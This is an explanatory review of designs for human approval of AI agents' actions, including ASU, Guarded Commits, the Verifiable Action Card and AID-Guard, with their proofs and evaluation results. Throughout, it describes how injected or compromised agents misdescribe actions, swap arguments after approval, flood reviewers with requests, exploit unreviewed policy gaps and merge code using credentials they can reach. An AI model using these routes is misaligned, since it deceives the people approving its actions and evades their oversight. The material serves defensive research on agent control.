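The team left independence out of its counts because the runtimes call the approval function inside the agent's own process, so they lack it by definition. How much this matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who controls the whole process can give the approval, but a prompt injection may only influence what the model writes.

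### How ASU handles one action

Kodathala and colleagues built ASU (Agent Step-Up) to test a design with all seven properties. "Step-up" is the banking term for asking for extra proof when a transaction is risky. Most of ASU's parts come from earlier designs, such as *SUDP* (2026), in which the user signs a permission for one specific operation.

Suppose the agent tries to delete `customers_old`. With ASU, it has no direct access to the database, so it must send the tool call to a gateway, a program on a separate computer that carries out consequential actions. The agent can add an explanation in its own words.

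The gateway turns the call into a standard description, which lists the tool, the type of action, every argument, everything the action targets, the user, the session and an expiry time. A standard form is needed because the same call can be written in many ways, for example with a full or a shortened file path. If a tool has a defined list of arguments, the gateway refuses any call with an argument not on the list. It then computes a digest of the description, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of it changes.

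Next, the gateway's policy allows the action, refuses it or requires the user's approval. If approval is required, the gateway stores the description and gives the agent only a reference number. The user opens an approval page that the gateway sends straight to their phone.

Trusted code draws a card on the page from the stored description. The card's title names everything the action targets, such as each recipient or file. Argument names chosen by the agent appear in a separate section, so that the agent can't imitate a trusted label. The agent's explanation is in a closed box marked as untrusted.

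If the user approves, the phone signs a value with a passkey, a signing key registered to the user:

signed value = hash(fixed label, digest of the action, approval number, one-time random value, digest of any allow rule)

Here "hash" is the function that produces digests. The signature covers this action and this approval, so nobody can transfer it to a different action or approval. The gateway checks the signature against the user's public key and keeps it as a receipt.

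The agent then repeats its request with the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored description, never a new copy from the agent. If the agent sends different arguments with the number, the gateway runs nothing.

The user can also tick "allow similar" to create an allow rule. The gateway writes the rule and the user's signature covers it. Only an amount (up to a cap) and free text (up to a maximum length) may vary, so a rule for paying one supplier can't be used to pay another. The rule expires, has a maximum number of uses and applies to one tool in one session. It is much narrower than the "always allow" clicks that Wang and colleagues criticised.

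The software adds little delay. In laptop tests, the gateway took 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needed approval and 3.4 milliseconds to check a signature, not counting network delays or the time a person takes to decide.

Despite its name, effect binding covers the call and its arguments but not their consequences. If the agent proposed `make clean`, the card would show the command but not the files the Makefile deletes. CAPER would identify those files by running the command. The card for `customers_old` would show the right table name but not that the billing system reads the table.

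### What the proof covers

Kodathala and colleagues modelled ASU and weaker designs in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol across an unlimited number of sessions. In these models, the attacker chooses every tool call, sees every signature and can send the gateway any message. Tamarin checked 53 statements, some of which the researchers expected to be false, and returned the expected verdict on all of them.

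For ASU, Tamarin verified that an action runs only if the user approved that action beforehand, and that each approval leads to at most one execution. It also verified that an allow rule never exceeds its approved amount or number of uses, and that a valid receipt proves that the user's device signed that exact action. The result for single use needs no special assumptions. The guarantee that the user approved the action relies on three:

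- The user decides from the trusted part of the card, not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner of the device can register a user's first passkey.
- The approval page is honest and shows the card that matches the value the phone signs.

When the team removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found the attack that it had ruled out.

The assumption about the page is necessary because the phone's passkey software doesn't display what it signs. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft web standard for payments, describes putting payment details in the signed field as a misuse, since the field exists to stop old signatures from being reused. W3C also warns that this method doesn't guarantee the user sees the details. Under the draft standard, the browser itself displays the payee and the amount, and a malicious website can't bypass the display. This display would strengthen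 an agent's payment requests, but the standard has no equivalent for an action such as deleting a table.

The receipt remains valid even if the agent misled the user with a false explanation, because the phone signed the digest of the real action. The receipt would then be solid evidence that the user approved the action, which may help a bank or an employer more than it helps the user.

Tamarin analysed a model of the protocol, not the gateway's 5,600 lines of code, so a programming error could still break a property that holds in the model. The model also leaves out the free text that may vary under an allow rule, and it can't show whether people will read the card.

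### Tests with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU with seven weaker designs, each lacking all or part of at least one of ASU's properties, and with a version of ASU that leaves the agent's explanation off the card. They scripted 28 scenarios in which a compromised agent does something beyond the user's task, and used programs with different decision rules in place of reviewers.

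Effect binding gave the clearest results. Four of the scenarios misuse an approval after the user gives it, by changing the action, repeating it or applying the approval to a different action. All four succeeded every time when the approval covered a whole session instead of a specific action. None succeeded against ASU with an approver that sometimes misses details.

Trusted rendering matters when the agent gives a false description of an action before it is approved. The team tested this on 609 pairs of a user's task and an injected task from the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent described the user's task but requested the injected one. The table shows how often the injected action ran.

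| What the approver sees | Approver compares the request with the task | Approver believes the agent's words |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

The approver that compares is a program that has the correct card in advance, so it catches every difference. Kodathala and colleagues call it an upper bound on what a person could do. Its 3% comes entirely from actions that the policy allowed without approval.

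When the agent's explanation was on the screen, the trusted card did not help the approver that believes the agent. That approver did better with an incomplete display that showed the payee and amount but not the explanation. For people who skim, removing the explanation could therefore matter more than adding detail, though the explanation might also help them understand an unfamiliar command. The experiment can't settle this because its approvers don't need help understanding commands.

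ASU's designers also wrote the scenarios, each of which uses one fixed method of attack. They acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to each design would do better against the weaker ones and might find weaknesses in ASU that these tests missed.

### Language models that read approval cards

The team also tested 15 language models from nine companies as approvers. Each model received the user's exact request and a proposed action, with instructions to approve only what the user had asked for. Of the proposed actions, 23 were dangerous and 11 were "near misses", harmless actions with a feature that might look suspicious, such as a large payment the user had requested. Every model judged each action four times in each of three views, for 6,120 decisions in total.

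| What the model sees | Dangerous actions refused | Harmless near misses refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 30% | 0% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 98% | 16% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 98% | 19% |

The last row is an average of the published rates for each model. The trusted card cut the miss rate from 70% to 2%. The models refused between 13% and 52% of the dangerous actions when they had only the agent's description, and between 90% and 100% when they had the card.

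When the agent left the harmful part out of its description, the approver had nothing to detect, so the 30% doesn't mean that the models judged badly. No approver could have told one dangerous action from a harmless one, because their descriptions were identical. CAPER's harmless twins showed the same problem with commands.

Most of the false alarms came from a flaw in the test material. To avoid using real content, the team had filled emails and uploads with labels such as "report placeholder". The card displayed the label, and many models refused the action because the agent appeared to be sending a placeholder instead of the report. This was the stated reason for 88 of the 103 refusals of harmless actions. The other 15 all concerned one payment, whose memo mentioned a credit that the user had not mentioned. Without the placeholder refusals, the false-alarm rate would be about 2%.

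The same flaw could have inflated the 98%, since a model might have refused a dangerous action because of the placeholder. But the placeholder was among the reasons given for only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of dangerous actions. Counting all 81 as misses would lower the 98% to 92%.

The models differed widely in how often they refused harmless cards. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro both refused every dangerous card, but Gemini 4 Argon refused none of the harmless ones, while GPT-6 Luna Pro refused 39%. The test included only 11 harmless actions, so these results mostly show how each model reacts to a placeholder.

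The agent's explanation didn't mislead the models once they could see the trusted card. Removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions for any model. Anthropic's classifier, however, did worse on overeager actions when its input included the agent's prose and tool results. The results may differ because Anthropic's classifier reads a whole session, while these models read a short explanation next to the facts that contradicted it.

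These tests were also easier than real work often is, because the user's request named the recipient, the subject or the amount, so the approver only had to compare two pieces of text. When a user instead asks an agent to "clean up the PR", an accurate card shows what the agent will do but not whether the user wants it.

### The second device made no measurable difference

ASU sends its requests to a phone because the agent can't control it. To test what the phone adds, Kodathala and colleagues also ran a version that showed the same trusted card on the agent's own computer instead, without a signature. Its results matched ASU's in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo test.

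The three differences came from ASU's allow rules, which the version without a phone didn't offer. In the scenario where the agent tries to reach a new recipient, the rules cut its success rate from 20% to 0% with an approver that sometimes misses details. But with a careless approver, they raised it from 30% to 70%, because one thoughtless click also approved later actions.

The phone could add little protection in these experiments because the attacker never took over the computer's display, so a card on the computer was as trustworthy as one on the phone. The case for the phone therefore rests on reasoning rather than measurements. Kodathala and colleagues think it is worth the trouble if the agent's computer may be compromised or someone else will need proof of the approval later. A second screen might also make people pay more attention, but nobody tested that.

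### Limits on requests only reduce the attacker's chances

ASU tries to stop an agent from wearing down the reviewer with a flood of requests. It allows one open request per session and six calls per minute, and it locks the agent out after three refusals. Against the simulated reviewer that sometimes misses details, these limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60%, depending on the settings. Each setting had only 20 trials, so the true rate for the default limits, measured at 60%, could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%.

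A simple calculation shows why the limits help so little. Suppose a reviewer approves each dangerous request by mistake with a probability of 20%, and the agent is locked out after three refusals. The chance that at least one request gets through is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

Without a limit, an agent that sent 30 requests would almost certainly succeed. If the reviewer missed only 5% of the requests, the agent's chance of success with the lockout would fall to about 14%. A clearer card could therefore reduce that chance more than a stricter limit would, if it made reviewers more accurate.

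The reviewer in these trials had a fixed chance of missing each kind of difference and, unlike the one in Turan's model, didn't tire. A tired reviewer would probably do worse. The team also assumed the miss probabilities, so the 45% to 60% result shows that limits alone are not enough but doesn't predict how often real reviewers would fail.

### Approval doesn't cover what policy already allows

Two of the 28 scenarios succeeded against every design because the policy never required approval. In one, nobody had set a limit on total spending, so a series of small payments added up to a large one. In the other, the agent changed its stored memory, which the policy allowed because the agent claimed the user had asked for it. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a policy shouldn't rely on such claims.

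A limit on the total solves the payment problem. Once the team set one, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. European payment rules similarly let providers skip the full check for payments of up to €30, but only while the total since the last check is at most €100 or the number of payments is at most five. By default, ASU requires approval again once a user's agents exceed five actions or $200 within ten minutes, excluding read-only actions. A busy coding agent could exceed five changes in ten minutes many times a day, so this protection would also add to the reviewer's workload.

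Letting an agent read without approval can also be a risk. In AgentDojo's tasks for the office chat service Slack, 19% of the injected actions ran even with the trusted card and an approver that never missed a difference. These actions only required fetching web pages, which the policy allowed without approval.

Such gaps also limited the benefit of requesting approval less often in the team's simulation of fatigue. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway requested approval for everything, and in 31% when it did so only for amounts and new payees. Actions that the policy let through without a request accounted for 25 of those 31 percentage points.

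### How people judge the exact action

Kodathala and colleagues assume in their proof that people decide from the card, but they tested no human reviewers. They also make no claims about how often people would catch an attack.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a study of 80 unpaid volunteers. The study didn't test ASU, but one of its four approval screens adds the exact arguments of the call, as ASU's card does. Each volunteer used one screen and made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set.

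| What the reviewer sees | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, linked to the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

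Showing reviewers the exact arguments helped, but they still approved over 40% of the unsafe requests, partly because two-thirds of those requests looked harmless by themselves. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the request names the right file, so a card like ASU's could be completely accurate without revealing the problem.

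To make such problems visible, Hossain and colleagues track which data went into each file. Their last screen shows a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" next to the user's restriction. Reviewers with this screen approved fewer unsafe requests than those who saw the same facts in a log, but only 20 reviewers used each screen and the difference could be due to chance.

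In the other third of the unsafe requests, a reviewer could recognise the violation from the call itself, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient. The volunteers still approved 10 of 40 with the log and 7 of 40 with the last screen, although both screens showed the restriction and the exact arguments. The language models in Kodathala and colleagues' test nearly always compared arguments with restrictions correctly, though on different requests. The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe.

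## Other defences placed around human approval

An ordinary program could have refused some of the requests that volunteers approved in Hossain and colleagues' study, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, before anyone saw them. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) proposes running such programs first and leaving people only the cases that fixed rules can't settle.

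### Fixed rules first, then a person

The first check is a program without a language model. In its strictest form, it blocks every call that is not on a list of the tools and arguments the current task needs. It also stops the agent from sending anything out after reading confidential data.

The system also tracks where the agent's information comes from. Once the agent reads content from an untrusted source, such as a web page or an incoming email, the system marks the whole session as tainted. Each tool has a severity score, from 3 for writing a file to 9 for changing a machine's settings, and sending out confidential data scores 10. A call that passes the fixed rules goes to a reviewer if it scores at least 8, or at least 3 in a tainted session.

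Suppose the permissions for tidying the test database cover only tables whose names begin with `tmp_`. The program then blocks the deletion of `customers_old`, regardless of what the agent has read or how tired the reviewer is. If the permissions cover every table, they allow the deletion. Deleting a file scores 7, and if deleting a table scored the same, a reviewer would see the request only in a tainted session. An agent that chose the wrong table without having read anything untrusted could therefore delete it without approval.

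How well the program blocks attacks depends heavily on the quality of its rules. Aljumaily and colleagues ran four versions of it on 33 attack variants that would otherwise have had an effect. A plain list of permitted tools let through 27, simple checks of the arguments let through 18, more careful checks let through 6, and the strictest version let through 1.

### What the simulation found

The main experiment uses 13 tasks and 12 tools. The tools and fixed rules are real code, but formulas stand in for the language model and the reviewer. The chance that the reviewer stops a violation is

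0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3 × *L*) × 0.93^*k*

where *L* is the average number of requests per harmless task and *k* counts the attacker's earlier attempts and the earlier requests in the session. With 0.57 requests per task, this reviewer stops about 75% of violations at first, but only 36% when *k* reaches 10.

The table shows the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the model and keeps trying. "Severe" means an action scoring 8 or more ran. Average harm is the score of each session's worst action, averaged over all sessions.

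| Fixed rules | Severe, no reviewer | Severe, with reviewer | Average harm, no reviewer | Average harm, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| List of permitted tools | 62% | 54% | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Careful checks of arguments | 8% | 2% | 2.92 | 1.70 |
| Permissions for the task | 0% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.26 |

In simulations by Aljumaily and colleagues, human review alone cut the success rate of a single injection from 63% to 18%, nearly as low as the 15% that careful argument checks achieved alone. It failed when the attacker could keep asking. Even a reviewer who never tired let severe actions through in 92.6% of sessions, because someone who misses 10% of violations will probably miss at least one of 25. The paper's conclusion that human review helps only behind fixed rules therefore holds for the persistent attacker but not for the single injection.

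With the strictest rules in place, asking a reviewer only about severe actions made no difference, because the rules had already blocked all of them. The improvement from 0.69 to 0.26 came from reviewing less severe actions in tainted sessions. Most of what remains at that point is false or misleading content in places where the agent may write, such as a wrong figure in a report. Fixed rules can't check whether a report is true, and the formula assumes that a person can do so as reliably as they would spot a forbidden recipient. HAT-Lab's participants rarely noticed that a medical report was false, so the real benefit could be much smaller.

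A reviewer also can't make up for missing rules. When each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, average harm with the reviewer rose from 0.27 to 0.80.

The simulated reviewer did slightly better with fewer requests. Dropping most of the automatic requests for severe actions and relying on the taint mark instead reduced requests by about a third and average harm from 0.21 to 0.19. But this made the system depend on the tracking. With the careful argument checks in place of the strictest rules, a complete failure of tracking raised the rate of severe actions from 1.7% to 7.7%. Aljumaily and colleagues therefore advise against reducing requests in ways that make one layer of protection rely on another.

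### A cap on requests

Aljumaily and colleagues propose automatically refusing every request beyond a fixed number per session, to stop an agent from asking until the reviewer makes a mistake. The table shows the results for a reviewer with no fixed rules.

| Requests allowed per session | Sessions under attack with a severe action | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
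| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No cap | 100.0% | 99.5% |

The cap restores a limit on harm, as the team claims, but the limit is useful only if the cap is very low. The limit also applies to each session separately. If each session has a 17.3% risk of a severe action and the attacker can start ten independent sessions, the chance of at least one severe action is about 85%. The request limits in Kodathala and colleagues' ASU also had to be very low to help much. With the strictest rules in place, a cap of one request reduced average harm from 0.24 to 0.04, but a cap of two reduced it only to 0.22.

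Low caps did little harm here because the tasks were short, with one to three calls each and about 0.6 requests per harmless task. A coding agent that triggers dozens of requests in one task would reach a cap of two almost immediately, and every later request would fail, even if it was safe.

### Results with real language models

Aljumaily and colleagues then used two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent on the same 13 tasks. Each model faced 156 attack sessions per defence. These runs included no real or simulated reviewer and no tainted-session rule, so all the study's results on human approval come from the simulation.

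| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, smaller model | Attacks that succeeded, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 42% | 67% |
| Careful checks of arguments | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the task | 1% | 8% |
| Guard model, no fixed rules | 10% | 0% |
| Guard model and permissions for the task | 0% | 0% |

The "guard model" here is the agent's own model, instructed to look for injections, combined with markings on untrusted text. All the attacks that passed the strictest rules came from one task, in which the agent is allowed to write a status report and the attacker wants it to include a false statement. If the sessions were spread evenly over the tasks, the larger model wrote the false report every time.

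The rules also caught the smaller model's own mistakes. Without them, the model took an unauthorised action in 40% of harmless sessions. With the strictest rules, it took no unauthorised actions in those sessions, and the share of harmless tasks it completed rose from 50% to 71%.

The larger model's guard stopped every attack, whereas every guard in the simulation eventually failed because the team had assumed that a guard weakens with each attempt. However, the attacks on the real models were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the guard might still have beaten it.

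A separate test contradicted another of the simulation's assumptions, that a model becomes steadily more likely to obey an injection as the attack gets stronger. At six supposedly increasing levels of strength, the smaller model obeyed 4%, 21%, 50%, 4%, 0% and 4% of the time. Aljumaily and colleagues concluded that the levels were different kinds of attack, not points on one scale. They had also assumed that a warning in the model's instructions would help a lot, but the test found no measurable benefit. When they repeated the simulation with the measured rates, the results for the fixed rules hardly changed, because the rules work the same way whatever the model does, but the simulated figures for guard models are much less trustworthy.

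The strictest rules' near-perfect score is partly a result of how they were tested. For each task, the researchers listed exactly what the user had authorised, and they used that list both to block actions and to decide which actions counted as violations. In practice, given a request such as "tidy up the test database", someone would first have to work out which tables the user means, and the researchers accept that this may require a language model.

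### Guarded Commits and the merge example

Fixed rules can block a forbidden action, but they don't show that anyone approved a permitted one. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for actions that nobody can cleanly undo, such as merging code into a protected branch. Wu and colleagues' CAPER can discard a command's effects inside a container, but it can't discard a merge on a company's server.

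Before AI agents, the person who approved a merge usually also held the login that carried it out. Now the agent's software may hold that login while a person reviews the code in a separate application, so the merge can go ahead without the person's approval. A log entry recording the approval is also of little use if it doesn't identify the version of the code the reviewer saw.

Suppose an agent proposes a change to source files, tests and deployment settings. With Guarded Commits, the merge would go through these steps:

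1. A component outside the agent's control fixes the version of the approval policy that applies. It also notes the current state of the ledger, a record to which entries can only be added. Another component checks that every planned route to the merge passes through the right kind of approval.
2. The reviewer sees the code changes, the test results, an automated analysis of the code and the repository's policies. The system stores this evidence and notes which version of the software displayed it.
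3. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects the change. The ledger entry records who decided, on what evidence and under which policy, and includes a digest of the approved code. For an edit, it includes digests of the code before and after, and of the edit itself.
4. The adapter, a component that alone holds the login for merging, compares the ledger entry with the merge that is about to happen.

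The adapter merges the code only if the workflow passed through the required approval, the decision used the policy and ledger state from step 1, and the code still has the same digest. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that decision or rule must also have met its own conditions. If the agent changes one line after the approval, the digest no longer matches and the adapter does not merge the code.

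*Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a simpler receipt for the same purpose. The receipt records the approver, the action, the target and the version of the code, and can be used only once. A new version of the code makes it invalid, even if the pull request and branch name stay the same. Approval for a test system doesn't cover the live one.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say GitHub's branch protection already ties an approval to the code changes, though not to the evidence or the policy version. They concede that their design adds little where a company's process already provides equivalent records and checks.

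### Replaying old decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design by replaying 271,035 records of past work in which people had reviewed code, translations or writing suggestions without using Guarded Commits. They measured how many of those reviews the system could have skipped, either by reusing an earlier decision on a matching case or by applying an automatic rule, such as one for changes that affect only documentation.

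| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews skipped by reuse alone | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Reviews skipped by reuse and rules | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Skipped reviews in which the person had decided differently | About 1% | About 42% | About 38% |

For code, the system would have avoided few reviews but seldom disagreed with the reviewer. For writing suggestions, it matched cases by the prompt template and the text before the suggestion, but not by the suggestion itself, so it could reuse a decision about one suggestion for a different one. That probably explains much of the disagreement over writing suggestions.

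The ledger did help locate a problem with the translations. One rule let short, low-risk passages skip review, and people had decided differently in roughly 63% of the cases the rule added. Many of these differences may have been small wording changes, because the researchers counted any edit as a disagreement.

The team also tested the component that checks approval routes on 999 artificial plans, some with a missing or wrong approval, and it classified all of them correctly. In 252,386 cases with a stored document, the system reproduced the document's digest exactly. These tests show that the record-keeping works, but not how the system holds up against an attacker or whether reviewers make better decisions with it. Bindschaedler and colleagues haven't compared it with an approval process in real use.

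The guarantee depends on keeping the login away from the agent. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands where the user's credentials are accessible, so an agent could merge without going through the adapter. The ledger can prove what evidence was on a reviewer's screen, but not that the reviewer read it.

### Three proposals for what the user approves

The remaining designs focus on the approval request itself. In *What You Approve Is What Executes*, Weng (2026) identifies a problem: coding agents write the summaries that users approve. Weng calls the property missing from this arrangement "consent integrity", and proposes a component between the agent and the operating system that would read the real command, file change or network request and write the approval text from it.

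This works only if the component sees every action and the agent cannot alter the display. Weng describes the paper as a first formulation and proof of concept. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) write in *The Verifiable Action Card* that Weng assumes both conditions instead of implementing them. They add that Weng tested the system on collections of shell commands, not working agents, and that it asked for approval too often. Such frequent requests are a serious drawback if fatigue makes reviewers less careful.

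Irshad and colleagues apply the same principle to web browsers, where the page can mislead both the agent and the user. A button labelled as saving a draft might send a payment. Their system ignores the label and reads the recipient, the amount and the destination from the form the browser is about to submit. It shows these on a card in the browser's own interface, which the page can't change, and makes "Deny" the default. The card shows a warning if the user's request didn't mention the recipient or the amount, or didn't call for such an action. Just before submission, the system checks the recipient and the amount again and stops if either has changed.

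The user has to trust the browser, the computer and the code that reads the form, but not the language model. Effect binding in ASU covers every argument. The recheck covers fewer, so a change to the text of a message would not necessarily stop the submission.

Irshad and colleagues ran the system in a working browser with five language models as the agent. Across 293 trials, attacks succeeded 78% of the time with no approval, 72% with an ordinary confirmation that repeated the page's label, and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without approval. Two of the five models were used in 248 of the trials. The paper gives the size of its test as 24 scenarios in most places and ten in another.

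No person judged any of these requests. With the ordinary confirmation, a program approved the action unless the label looked alarming. With the card, a program refused everything that carried a warning. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the card's accuracy, but the two programs also followed different rules. The 0% shows that the warning appeared whenever it was needed, but the test did not measure whether people would act on it. In Hossain and colleagues' study, real reviewers who saw the exact arguments without such a warning still approved 43% of unsafe requests.

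The card never led the program to refuse a legitimate task, but the tasks made this easy because users stated any outside recipient or amount in their request. Someone who asks an agent to pay the plumber's invoice usually states neither, because both are on the invoice. The card would then show a warning for a normal payment, and users who see many such warnings may learn to ignore them. Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that their word matching can raise false alarms, and they propose a study with real users.

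*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) moves the approval earlier. A language model may draft a list of the effects the agent is allowed to have, but the draft has no authority. A trusted screen shows the user every part of the list that would let the agent act, and the user signs the list. A gateway then checks that each call matches exactly one permitted effect, and that every security-relevant value in the call comes from the signed list or a verified source. Later risk checks can't remove a confirmation step that the user approved.

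The guarantee therefore covers a set of actions, not just the next one. The user has to trust the screen, the gateway and the system maintainers' definitions of what each operation does. If a definition omits a side effect, so will the list the user signs. A developer could list the tables an agent may delete, which would protect `customers_old` unless it was on the list.

People may not choose carefully when they approve actions in advance. In Yan's study, people who set standing rules for broad categories such as deletion blocked less unauthorised activity than people who judged each action. Rules that list exact tables might work better than broad categories.

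The table compares how these designs handle the four places where approval can fail. The column on reviewers who approve without examining is based on reasoning or simulation, because Aljumaily, Bindschaedler, Irshad and their colleagues didn't observe real reviewers using their designs.

| Design | Guard misjudges the action | Reviewer approves without examining | Request misdescribes the action | A different action runs |
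|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, tracking and review (Aljumaily and colleagues) | Partly: fixed rules block calls outside the task | Partly: fewer requests and a cap | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Guarded Commits (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Only afterwards: the ledger shows which rule decided | Not addressed | Partly: stores the evidence shown | Yes, if only the adapter holds the login |
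| Consent integrity (Weng) | Not addressed | Not addressed | In principle, with a trusted display | In principle, if the component sees every action |
| Verifiable Action Card (Irshad and colleagues) | Partly: fixed checks flag unexpected recipients and amounts | Partly: warning, with "Deny" as the default | Yes, for actions in the browser | Partly: rechecks recipient and amount |
| *AID-Guard* | Partly: blocks calls outside the signed list | Not addressed | Yes, if the definitions are right | Yes, each call must match the signed list |
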